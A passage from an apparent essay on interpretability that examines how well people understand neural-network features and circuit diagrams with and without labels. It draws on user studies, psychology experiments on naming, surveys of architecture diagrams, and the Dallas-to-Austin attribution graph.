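| Localizability (× 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

The first three rows give medians and the last gives averages. Even the lowest localizability score is well above what random clicking would produce, so people can evidently find features in new photographs without a label. It is less clear how much of this they learned from the panel. In Zimmermann and colleagues' covering task, people beat chance without any information about the unit. Colin and colleagues don't report how well people click without seeing the panel, and clicking on the animal in the middle may account for part of the score.

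ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. Some of these gaps depend on how the researchers computed the heatmaps. When they scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, every model's localizability fell. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S dropped below DINOv3 and CLIP, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place. The claim that DINOv3's features are harder to locate therefore looks weak.

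### A correlation across six models

Models whose features were easy to locate also had features that were easy to describe. Localizability correlated with plausibility at r = 0.84 and with agreement at r = 0.82. Colin and colleagues conclude that the tasks measure one stable property of a model, and that either may be enough in future work. If so, researchers could rank models by counting clicks, without collecting written descriptions.

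With only six models, these correlations are very uncertain. For r = 0.84, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.98. The correlation is also between medians for whole models, so it is weak evidence about single features. Within each model, the features that are easiest to locate could be the hardest to describe, and the medians would still rise together across models if some models' features were generally a bit easier on both tasks than others'.

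In an appendix, Colin and colleagues show features with every combination of high and low localizability and plausibility, so a high click score for the dog-head unit doesn't guarantee that people would agree to call it a dog-head unit.

There may also be a simple reason why the scores rise together. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each heatmap is with the formula

$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x \rVert_1 / \lVert x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1},$$

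where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their values and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 1 if only one pixel is active and 0 if all are equally active. For a heatmap of four pixels, two of them equally active, it is about 0.59. Models with more concentrated heatmaps scored higher on localizability (a correlation of 0.91) and on plausibility (0.99). A small bright spot helps both a person who has to click and a person who has to write, so a clear panel could raise both scores even if clicking and describing call on different kinds of understanding.

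The small number of models also weakens the finding that gave the paper its title. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's interpretability and its performance at classifying or segmenting images, and concluded that the two are largely unrelated. But plausibility and segmentation performance had a large negative correlation (−0.77), and six models are too few to distinguish a real relationship of that size from chance.

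### Confident and wrong

DINOv2 scored highest of the six models on confidence, but lowest on localizability and agreement in the original scoring, and second-lowest on plausibility. Confidence was only weakly related to the quality of a description, correlating at 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. People who feel they have understood a picture may therefore be mistaken, and a researcher who works alone to label features has no second description to compare with.

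The appendix also sorts features by confidence and plausibility, and prints a participant's description and both scores above each feature's pictures. Some participants were confident in descriptions that scored low on plausibility, or unsure of ones that scored high. The same could happen with the dog-head unit. If it responds to fur, one person might confidently write "dog" while another hesitantly writes "something hairy".

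A low plausibility score doesn't prove that a description is wrong, though. CLIP learned from images and their accompanying text, so it probably handles common nouns better than unusual visual properties. Someone who described a high-low frequency detector as "sharp on one side, blurry on the other" would be right, but might get a poor score. Some of the descriptions counted as confident misnamings could be correct ones that CLIP scored too low.

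The score can also be too high, because CLIP compares the words with the photographs, not with the feature. If all nine squares show a snout against grass, "snout" and "grass" may both score well, even if only one of them drives the activation. Using cropped squares instead of whole photographs reduces this problem. Colin and colleagues describe a feature that seems to respond to the bulging eyes of stingrays. With whole photographs, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both score 0.312. With squares, the more specific description scores 0.290 and "stingray" scores 0.261.

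Colin and colleagues also rescored every description with six other models that match images with text. The new scores correlated with the originals at roughly 0.7 to 0.9, and ViT-B still ranked above the four foundation models. The ranking is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of CLIP, but the other scoring models were also trained on images paired with text, so they may share its biases. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy, because there is no reliable way to compare a sentence with a feature of the vision models they studied.

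### Drawings that make no sense without a phrase

To test whether words help, researchers have to give them to some people and withhold them from others. Bower, Karlin and Dueck (1975) did this in *Comprehension and memory for pictures* with droodles, which are simple drawings that look meaningless until somebody explains them. One droodle in the study shows an early bird who caught a very strong worm.

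Eighteen students looked at 28 droodles for ten seconds each. Half of them heard a phrase explaining each drawing as it appeared. All the students then had ten minutes to sketch as many drawings as they could remember. Those who had heard the phrases recalled 70 per cent of the drawings on average, and the others recalled 51 per cent.

In a second experiment, 16 students studied 30 pairs of drawings, and one group also got a phrase linking the two drawings in each pair. For one pair, the phrase explained that the first drawing was uncooked spaghetti and the second was the same spaghetti cooked, with meatballs. The students later saw one drawing from each pair and had to sketch its partner. The group given phrases got 73 per cent right, compared with 44 per cent for the group without them.

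Bower and colleagues then shuffled the pairs and tested four more people, telling them what each drawing showed but nothing that linked the two drawings in a pair. These people recalled only about a quarter of the partners. Bower and colleagues conclude that naming the parts helps little unless people also learn how the parts are related. That would matter for circuit diagrams, where a reader can know the label of every node and still not understand what the circuit does. But this test included only four people, and shuffling separated drawings that belonged together, which may itself have caused confusion.

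A phrase makes so much difference to a droodle because the drawing was designed to be unintelligible. Nine photographs of dogs are intelligible without a label, so a label adds much less. A synthetic image in which nobody can make out an object is more like a droodle. The experiments measured memory, and a phrase can help people remember a drawing without helping them predict anything. The person who draws a droodle also decides what it shows, so the phrase can't be wrong in the way that a label for a network unit can.

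### Names for aliens

Learning a category from examples is closer to what a viewer of an example grid has to do. In 2007, Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland taught adults to tell apart two kinds of alien, one to approach and one to avoid. Participants got feedback after each answer, and some also got an invented name for the alien's kind. The names were redundant, since the feedback already showed which kind it was, but people who got them learned faster. *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'* (Kaicher, 2025) explains that they also learned faster than people who got a nonlinguistic cue.

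The evidence for this effect is mixed. FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Kaicher and colleagues in 2026. It failed because people with labels didn't learn faster. A conference abstract, *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation*, describes two experiments in which one group saw the names "Libach" and "Wonter" after the feedback. The categories were dangerous and harmless in one experiment, and fish swimming with or against a current in the other. The group with names learned faster in both and still did better a day later. The advantage may be real but sensitive to details of the procedure.

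If the benefit is real, an arbitrary name may help by encouraging people to treat a set of examples as one kind of thing and look for what they share. The name "Libach" doesn't describe an alien, just as "4b:409" doesn't describe a unit. A label like "dog heads" helps in a different way, by describing what the examples share.

Labels can also make learning harder. Colunga points to a 2011 experiment by Brojde and colleagues in which labels hindered people who had to sort objects by texture and ignore shape. English nouns mostly distinguish objects by shape, so a name may prompt people to look for a shape. This habit would mislead someone interpreting the InceptionV1 unit that looked like a dog-head detector but responds to fur texture.

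### Features that are easy to name

Knowing a language can help people learn even when nobody is speaking. In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) tested whether people learn a rule more easily when they already have a word for the feature it depends on. Participants sorted circles made of three coloured slices into two boxes and learned from feedback. The colour of one slice always predicted the right box, so someone who noticed that blue went in box A could sort every circle correctly. Half the participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange, while the other half saw colours that are hard to name, including one that some people call "grey" and others "light dusty rose".

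To find such colours, Zettersten and Lupyan used almost three million answers from an online survey of colour names. They measured how easy each colour is to name with Simpson's diversity index,

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{R} \frac{n_i(n_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)},$$

where N is the number of answers, R is the number of different names, and n_i is how many people gave name i. D is the probability that two answers picked at random are the same. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", it is (30 + 12)/90, or about 0.47. The blue in the experiment had a D of 0.67 and the greyish rose 0.05. The agreement score of Colin and colleagues measures something similar for network features, except that it also gives credit for different words with similar meanings.

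In the first experiment, 50 people completed 24 trials each and were right 84.0 per cent of the time with easy-to-name colours and 67.7 per cent with hard-to-name ones. A second experiment changed the colours so that the two that mattered were harder to tell apart in the easy-to-name group, and the scores were 82.7 and 75.0 per cent. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores), was 1.01 in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second.

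In the first experiments, the colours with common names were also much more vivid than the others, and people were quicker to recognise two patches of them as identical, so names may not explain the whole advantage. Zettersten and Lupyan reduced the difference in vividness in a later experiment and still found a large effect. Their last experiment has the best control because it used the same silhouettes in both groups and rotated them to make them easier or harder to name. The effect there was 0.46, the smallest of the seven experiments, which suggests that some of the advantage in the others came from something besides names.

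People often learned the rule even when the colours were hard to name. Across the first two experiments, 34 of the 50 people who saw hard-to-name colours got at least six of the last eight trials right, compared with 48 of the 50 who saw easy-to-name ones. Having a ready word therefore helps but isn't necessary, although some of the 34 may have made up a phrase.

*Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 90 adults and 97 children aged four to six. Both groups learned better with easy-to-name colours, but the effect was about half as large in the children (0.57 in their final block of trials, compared with 1.06 in the adults). Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better with those colours, as one would expect if the words help. However, these children may also be ahead in other ways.

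Zettersten and Lupyan also cite experiments in which a distracting verbal task disrupted the learning of categories that are easy to put into words. If silent naming helps people with colours, it probably also helps them with example grids. Features without a name would then be harder to learn from a grid, even if nobody asked for a description. People would also be more likely to choose the wrong feature if it had a name and the right one didn't. For example, a viewer who sees nine dogs with an unusual pattern of light and dark fur will probably think of "dog" first.

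### What a name does to memory

Bower and colleagues also tested whether a phrase changes how people remember a drawing. A week after the first experiment, the students saw sets of three drawings: the original, a version changed to fit the phrase better, and a version changed by a similar amount to fit it worse. They ranked the three by similarity to the drawing they remembered, with 1 for the most similar.

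| | Heard the phrase | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the version that fits better | 2.17 | 2.34 |
| Average rank of the version that fits worse | 2.76 | 2.48 |
| Chose the original | 92% | 84% |

Students who had heard the phrase favoured the version that fitted it over the one that fitted worse, and by a wider margin than the other students did. Bower and colleagues interpret this as memory shifting towards the typical example. But most of the difference between the groups arose because students with the phrase were better at rejecting the version that fitted worse. They also recognised the original at least as well as the others (their lead of eight points wasn't statistically significant). The phrase seems to have made them more alert to changes that contradicted it and slightly less alert to changes that agreed with it.

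The idea that words distort visual memory goes back to a 1932 study by Carmichael, Hogan and Walter. They showed people ambiguous figures, such as two circles joined by a line, and told some that the figure looked like eyeglasses and others that it looked like a dumbbell. People later tended to draw the figure to look more like the object they had heard named. Bower and colleagues call the evidence since then equivocal. In *Some Past and Present Projects*, a summary of his research, Lupyan reports that people who label a picture of a chair as "chair" find it harder to remember whether they have seen that particular chair.

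Researchers who rely on memory may not notice that a label is wrong. Someone who has labelled a grid of photographs "dog heads" may remember nine dogs and forget the photographs that would have cast doubt on the label, such as one of a dog with its head turned away or one of a fox. The safest way to avoid this is to write the label down and then look at the photographs again.

### The same feature with and without its label

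Participants in the study by Colin and colleagues saw no labels, and the psychologists' drawings and aliens didn't come from a neural network. So none of these experiments compares how well people understand the same network feature with and without its label. A small change to the localizability task would allow that comparison. Researchers could show every participant the same panel, with a correct label under it for some and a wrong one for others, and compare where they click. The output units of an image classifier would suit this best, because their correct labels are already known.

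The psychological results suggest that a correct label would help most when the panel contains only a synthetic image, and might add little to nine clear photographs with heatmaps. The group given wrong labels would show how far people trust words over pictures. For example, if all nine heatmaps are bright over dogs' heads but the label is "grass", some people will click on the head and others on the lawn, but nobody yet knows how many would choose each.

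## Interviews and surveys on how neural network diagrams are read

The experiments so far used pictures of single features, or drawings and invented creatures from psychology. Someone who reads a diagram also has to work out what the arrows, boxes and colours stand for. The closest evidence on how people do this comes from research on architecture diagrams, the figures in research papers that show a network's layers, their order and the data that pass between them. Guy Clarke Marshall, André Freitas and Caroline Jay, of the University of Manchester, interviewed people who use these diagrams and surveyed published examples.

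### Twelve experts and four circles

In *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (2020), Marshall, Freitas and Jay interviewed five PhD students, four postdoctoral researchers and three data scientists for about an hour each. Eight specialised in language, three in computer vision and one in AI for physics. The interviewees talked about how they make and use diagrams, sorted cards, and commented on six published diagrams without seeing the articles' text.

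Some of the diagrams showed a vector, which is a list of numbers, as a set of circles. Participants disagreed about whether four circles meant four numbers. Two took the count literally, and one of them said, "If you have four, it means you have four." Five thought the count was arbitrary, including one who argued that a real vector would need far more than four dimensions. Three others were unsure. A short legend would have settled the question, but a label saying that the circles represent a word would not, because readers still wouldn't know how many numbers the network uses for that word.

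Participants also disagreed about the arrows in one diagram. One person praised them for making it clear where to go next, while another complained that the diagram lacked direction. The evidence of disagreement about colour is weaker. One participant said that inconsistent colours suggested differences that probably weren't there, and another wanted to know what the colours were for, but Marshall and colleagues don't report two people reading the same colour in conflicting ways. They don't report conflicting readings of boxes either, although they quote Justin Zobel's complaint, in a writing guide, about diagrams in which boxes mean different things in different places.

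Participants also had trouble with the words in diagrams. One thought a diagram might be easy to understand because they already knew what a "resnet" was (a common design for image networks). Another had never used one and didn't know what the label "resnet-34" meant. Nine of the twelve participants were frustrated by unexplained symbols, and ten said the field has no standard visual language.

In the card-sorting exercise, participants chose the tasks for which diagrams mattered most to them and those for which they never used diagrams. Eight put understanding how the system works among the most important, but there was little agreement otherwise. For example, four gave high priority to using diagrams as a memory aid, and five said they never did this. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was 0.12 for the choice of top tasks, only slightly above chance. A diagram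 may therefore need no further explanation for one of these purposes but a lot for another.

Three participants said they look at the diagram before reading the text. One of the data scientists reads the surrounding paragraphs only when a diagram makes no sense. So some experts try to use these figures without the article, but they still have the words inside the figure.

The research team already knew all the participants, though the interviewer may not have. Nobody checked whose interpretations were correct, and participants didn't have the articles, which readers would normally use to resolve doubts. Twelve people are too few to establish how often readers misunderstand diagrams, but a disagreement between even two of them shows that experts can interpret the same mark differently.

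### Forty diagrams, no two alike

In *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) measured how much neural network diagrams vary. They randomly sampled 114 papers from eight conferences on language processing and neural networks, held between 2016 and 2018, and found 40 diagrams. One person checked each diagram for 69 features, 24 about its content (such as whether it included an example input) and 45 about how it was drawn (such as whether it used dotted arrows).

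No two diagrams had the same combination of the 45 drawing features. This sounds more striking than it is. Forty diagrams make 780 pairs, and if any two diagrams agreed on each feature with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the expected number of exact matches would be

$$780 \times 0.8^{45} \approx 0.03.$$

Even fairly uniform diagrams would probably not match exactly, so the frequencies of single features are more informative. Arrows appeared in 37 of the 40 diagrams, an ellipsis in 24, layer labels in 19 and dotted arrows in 17. None used UML, a standard notation for diagrams of software.

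Marshall and colleagues chose which features to record before they collected the diagrams. They acknowledge that they left out colour relationships and whether a diagram had a key, so the survey can't show how many did. Twenty-four of the diagrams had captions longer than one sentence, perhaps because their authors had trouble fitting everything into the drawing.

In *Understanding scholarly Natural Language Processing system diagrams*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2020) found nine ways of drawing a vector at a single conference in 2019, including circles, stacked squares and a plain rectangle. One diagram they examined contains 23 words, five of which are "embedding". Its caption explains what each coloured box shows, which they describe as quite unusual. The caption also explains a plus sign, but the diagram shows a plus sign inside a circle. They think a diagram could show the same content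 with fewer words, for instance by placing boxes inside other boxes.

Inconsistency in the published figures also explains why the interviewees disagreed about the circles. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) reproduces a diagram in which a pair of circles stands for exactly two vectors, but three circles elsewhere stand for as many vectors as the sentence has words. A reader who applied either rule throughout would misread part of the diagram.

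The largest survey covered all 195 long papers from a 2017 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) checked 119 neural network diagrams against twelve guidelines based on the interviews. Sixty-five diagrams did not follow the guideline to use only one type of arrow for the flow of information. Colour appeared in 82 diagrams, and in 49 of these it was only decorative.

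Only 17 diagrams broke the guideline to be self-contained, meaning understandable without the article. A self-contained diagram can still be full of English labels, so this count doesn't show that most of the figures work without words. The researchers judged this themselves instead of testing readers, and it was one of five guidelines with less than good agreement when two people rated 17 diagrams. Papers whose diagrams followed at least ten guidelines tended to have more citations. That is weak evidence that readers understood the diagrams better, since well-known authors may both attract more citations and draw better figures.

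### Why no standard has formed

Marshall and colleagues doubt that the variety of diagram styles is an accident, because copying an existing style is easier than inventing one. They argue that neural networks are complicated, that nobody has found an obviously good way to draw them, and that authors want to show different things. One author might emphasise the operations, another the shape of the data, and a third the part of the network that is new. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that the field may be too young to have settled on conventions. Elsewhere they say researchers may ignore existing standards such as UML because these can't easily show how the dimensions of the data change between layers.

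These hypotheses are reasonable, but they rest largely on guessing what authors were thinking from their finished drawings. The interviews also suggest a simpler explanation. Six of the twelve participants had no systematic method for making diagrams, and the twelve used 16 different programs between them. Conferences control the format of the text closely but mostly leave the diagrams to authors and reviewers. Authors face no penalty for inventing a new kind of arrow and gain little from adopting somebody else's until other people do too.

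In electronics, professional bodies maintain standard symbols. Suppose a diagram shows two resistors in a row between a supply voltage and ground, with an output wire attached between them. A trained reader recognises a voltage divider and knows that, if little current leaves through the output,

$$V_{\text{out}} = V_{\text{in}}\,\frac{R_2}{R_1 + R_2},$$

where R₂ is the resistor next to ground. With a 9-volt supply and two equal resistors, the output is 4.5 volts. The reader doesn't need the label "voltage divider" or a sentence explaining the zigzag lines.

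An electronic circuit diagram needs some text, such as resistor values and chip part numbers. It also needs a legend, but engineers learn it in training instead of finding it beside each figure. The legend isn't universal, since American diagrams traditionally show a resistor as a zigzag and the international standard uses a rectangle. The symbols can replace much of the explanation because a resistor obeys the same law in every circuit. The operations in a neural network's architecture also have fixed mathematical definitions, so a similar standard should be possible for architecture diagrams.

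### Abbott's notation

*Neural Circuit Diagrams* (Abbott, 2024) proposes a notation for diagrams of neural network architectures. These diagrams don't show the "circuits" that researchers find in trained networks. Data move from left to right along wires. Each wire represents one dimension of a table and is marked with its length, so a table with four rows and three columns appears as two wires marked 4 and 3. A dashed line separates the wires of one table from those of another.

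Suppose the network applies a function G to each row of this table, turning three numbers into two. The wire marked 3 enters G and a wire marked 2 comes out. The wire marked 4 passes over G without entering it, which means that G acts on each of the four rows separately. The reader can see without a written explanation that the result is a table with four rows and two columns.

An operation called SoftMax shows why this matters. It turns a list of numbers v into positive numbers that add up to 1:

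$$\text{SoftMax}(v)_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}.$$

Applied to a table, it can work along the rows or down the columns, with different results:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \ln 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{rows}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 3/4 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \ln 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{columns}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 3/4 \\ 1/2 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

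A box labelled "SoftMax" is correct whichever direction the operation works in, so it doesn't show which one is meant. Abbott draws SoftMax as a triangle, and the wire that enters it shows the direction. Abbott criticises the diagrams and equations in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, for leaving this out. Explaining the existing marks more fully wouldn't help, because they don't contain this information.

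Abbott's notation replaces some words with conventions that a newcomer has to learn. Few people would guess that a wire passing over a symbol means repetition. Wires are still labeled with their lengths, and some components with their names. Abbott also adds written descriptions to a diagram of the transformer's attention mechanism, calling them unnecessary but clarifying.

Abbott supports the proposal by drawing several well-known architectures and providing matching code. The drawings show that the notation can express these architectures, but not that people read it more accurately than ordinary figures. Abbott and Zardini (2026), in *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, have since given the approach a formal mathematical basis and written software that draws the diagrams and converts models into working code. They also cite work that used the notation to derive faster ways of computing attention,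 but Abbott co-authored that work. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) mentions the notation but uses an older one that goes back to the physicist Roger Penrose.

Evidence that other groups have adopted Abbott's notation is hard to find, and so are experiments with readers. In a simple experiment, researchers would teach people the notation for an hour, show them SoftMax in either an ordinary figure or one of Abbott's, and ask them to calculate the output.

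### From how a network is built to what it does

The designer of a network chooses the parts in an architecture diagram and can say what they are, but researchers have to discover what the units in a circuit diagram respond to, and they may be wrong. An architecture diagram of InceptionV1, for example, is as accurate before training as after it, but the network has no dog-head unit until it is trained. Abbott and Zardini similarly separate the study of architectures from the "black-box" behaviour of trained networks.

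The experts disagreed about the four circles because nobody had told them whether the number mattered, not because of this difference. People who draw circuit diagrams therefore shouldn't assume that specialists will agree on undefined marks either. For example, if a diagram shows five edges entering a unit, some readers may think it has only five inputs, while others assume that the author left out the weak ones. The author can prevent this misunderstanding with a legend.

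Circuit diagrams may vary as much as architecture diagrams, and people may misread them as often, but both claims are conjecture. Circuit diagrams may vary less when researchers make them with the same software. Labels like "dog head" may also confuse fewer readers than "resnet-34" does, because most people know what "dog head" means.

A standard for circuit diagrams could establish that red always means inhibition, so readers would no longer need a legend for it. Electronics has standard symbols too, but it also has a catalogue of parts whose behaviour engineers already know. No such catalogue exists for the units of a trained network, so even if a committee agreed on a symbol for "dog-head unit", researchers would still have to find out which units it applies to.

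## Reading a circuit diagram with and without its words

A circuit diagram combines feature visualisations, coloured marks and names, so a reader who loses the words may lose several kinds of help at once. How much they lose depends on the diagram. Small pictures can replace most of the names in a diagram of a unit that detects cars in InceptionV1. In a diagram of the steps a language model takes to get from Dallas to Austin, researchers wrote the names by hand, and a newcomer would mostly remember those names.

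### A car made of windows and wheels

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show the car unit, 4c:447, with three units from the layer before, which they call windows (4b:237), car body (4b:491) and wheels (4b:373). Each unit appears as a feature visualisation. Each of the three earlier units also has a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, one for each weight.

As in the dog-head circuit, a feature's effect depends on its position, so a wheel can excite the car unit in one part of the unit's input region and inhibit it in another. A red square marks a position where the earlier unit excites the car unit when it fires, and a blue square marks a position where it inhibits the car unit. The windows grid is red at the top and blue at the bottom, and the wheels grid is the reverse. The car-body grid is mostly red, especially in the lower half.

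To find the car unit's activation at one place in the image, the network computes

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} w_{c,i,j}\, a_{c,i,j}\Big),$$

where a with subscripts c, i and j is the activation of earlier unit c at position (i, j) of the region, w is the weight in the corresponding square, and b is a constant. For a small invented version, suppose there are only two positions, top and bottom, and b is zero. The windows unit has weights of +2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and the wheels unit has −1 at the top and +2 at the bottom. If both units fire with a strength of 1, a car the right way up gives 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the network replaces with zero.

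A reader who thinks that red means inhibition will reverse every sign. The upright car then scores −4 and the upside-down car +2, so the reader concludes that the unit detects upside-down cars. Nothing in the windows and wheels grids would reveal the mistake. The car-body grid might, since it would be odd for the body of a car to inhibit a car detector. A one-line legend would prevent the mistake. Without one, readers can sometimes work out what the colours mean by choosing the interpretation that makes the circuit sensible, but then they can't use the fact that it makes sense as evidence that the unit detects cars.

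The labels are easier to do without, because the feature visualisations probably look enough like windows and wheels for a reader with the legend to guess what the circuit detects. *Visualizing Weights*, by Voss and colleagues, includes a figure of a car unit that hardly needs a colour legend either. For each position, they treat the weights from all the earlier units as a direction and put a feature visualisation of that direction in the corresponding place, which produces a grid of small images with windows above wheels. They warn that this fails where one position responds to several very different things. The method also makes inhibition harder to see, because each image shows what the weights at a position favour but not what they count against.

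The article's text explains some things that the car diagram doesn't show. Olah and colleagues report that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly respond to dogs, rather than keeping a pure car unit, perhaps because cars and dogs rarely appear together and sharing saves units. A reader who sees the label "dog" on one of those later units will misread any edge that carries information about cars. The problem grows quickly with the number of meanings. Olah and colleagues point out that a single edge between two units with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections.

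The diagram also leaves out most of the car unit's inputs. The layer before has 512 channels, so the car unit has 512 × 25 = 12,800 weights of this kind, and three grids show 75 of them. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights and don't know how much the many small ones contribute. Anthropic researchers have since found that the useful connections between features in a language model are scattered across the whole range of sizes, so choosing the largest can miss some that matter.

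Even a diagram that shows every weight could mislead. When several steps separate two units, researchers often multiply the weights along the way into one direct weight, ignoring the points where the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Voss and colleagues show how this goes wrong for a unit that detects boundaries between fine detail and blur. Units that respond to fine detail excite it in some contexts and inhibit it in others. Multiplying out the weights cancels the two effects, so the diagram shows almost no influence. A legend can warn readers about this, but they can't recover the missing influence from the picture.

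### From Dallas to Austin

The second diagram, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), concerns a single answer from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would probably go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

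*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for finding out. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of neurons that processes each position separately. The neurons in the MLPs tend to be polysemantic, so the researchers train a substitute for them called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles an SAE, but it predicts the MLPs' outputs from their inputs instead of reproducing its own input. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The researchers call the original model with this substitute in place the "replacement model".

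The substitute is imperfect, and Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways to deal with its errors. A full replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions as they are, so errors can build up from layer to layer. A local replacement model adds back the difference between the prediction and the true output. An attribution graph uses a local replacement model, which gives the same answer as the original model on the chosen prompt regardless of how good its features are. The correct answer "Austin" is therefore no evidence that the features are good.

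The researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had for this prompt, along with the factors that rescale activations between layers. The direct influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple product. If feature s has activation a_s, the edge from s to t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

and the total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges plus a constant. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The car diagram shows only w, which is the same for every photograph. An attribution graph shows the product, which changes with the prompt.

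The graph's nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the likely next words and the error nodes. An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to predict. It has outgoing edges because the missing part affects later features, but no incoming edges because nobody has explained what produced it. Hanna and colleagues have published software that computes these edges for open models.

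The full graph has far too many nodes to read, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the results so that the edges entering each node add up to 1. If N is the table of scaled weights, then

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length, where I is the identity matrix. Suppose half of the input to "Austin" comes from node t, and 40 per cent of the input to t comes from node s. The path from s through t then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The researchers keep the most influential nodes until these account for a chosen share of the total, such as 80 per cent. In the interactive version, a node's horizontal position shows which word of the prompt it belongs to and its height shows the layer, so influence runs upwards from the prompt to the answer. Few newcomers would guess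 this.

### Boxes with names on them

A pruned graph is still hard to read, so Lindsey and colleagues group features that seem to play similar roles into "supernodes" and name each one by hand. In the published figure, "Dallas" excites "Texas", and "capital" and "state" excite "say a capital". Both "Texas" and "say a capital" excite "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. The figure also shows a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

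In a public version of the graph for Google's small open model Gemma 2, a single name, "capital cities/say a capital city", covers four features from layers 7, 16, 17 and 21. One of them has the address 21_5943_10, meaning layer 21, feature 5943, position 10 in the prompt. "Capital cities" suggests that the features respond to capitals in the text, while "say a capital city" suggests that they make the model more likely to name one, and a feature could do either without the other.

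Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups by changing the activations of the features in them and observing the effects later in the model. They did this in the original model. A test in the replacement model could have confirmed a quirk of the replacement. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals.

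The researchers also replaced the "Texas" features with features from a prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta". Features for places that aren't American states, such as China, produced the right capital too, but only at greater strength.

### Calling it G0034

In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott ridicules three mistakes that he thought were damaging AI's credibility. Ireson-Paine notes, on a web page of the same name, that McDermott admits to all three himself. One is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes part of a program will do.

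McDermott's example is a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". Readers will think the program understands something, and the programmer may too. The remedy, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) discusses, is to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anybody can still be convinced that it implements part of understanding. He didn't object to all descriptive names. He thought the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which is duller but describes what it did.

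The Dallas graph looks like this after the same treatment:

| With the names | With arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" excites "Texas", which excites "say Austin" | G1 excites G2, which excites G3 |
| "Capital" excites "say a capital", which also excites "say Austin" | G4 excites G5, which also excites G3 |
| "Dallas" also excites "say Austin" directly | G1 also excites G3 directly |
| Suppressing "Dallas" weakens "Texas" but hardly affects "say a capital" | Suppressing G1 weakens G2 but hardly affects G5 |
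| Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" | Replacing G2 with G6 changes the output from word A to word B |

The connections, their signs and their sizes remain without the words, and so do the effects of the interventions. Someone with only the right-hand column could predict what suppressing G1 does to G3. They could also see that there is both a direct route and one with an intermediate step, which was half of what Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know.

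Without the labels, a reader can't tell that the model found a state and then its capital. The right-hand column would fit a model completing "the language of the country containing Lyon is" just as well, or a process that no short phrase describes. The reader can still see that the graph has two steps, but can't infer from this that the model reasoned about places in two steps.

The table is stricter than it has to be, because it also hides the words of the prompt and the answer. Those words are the model's input and output, not labels someone added, and McDermott's test gives no reason to remove them. If they stay, the last row shows that replacing G2 with features from a prompt about Oakland changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A reader who knows some American geography will suspect that G2 has to do with Texas. The hand-written name saves this reader some work, but the evidence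 for it is already in the row.

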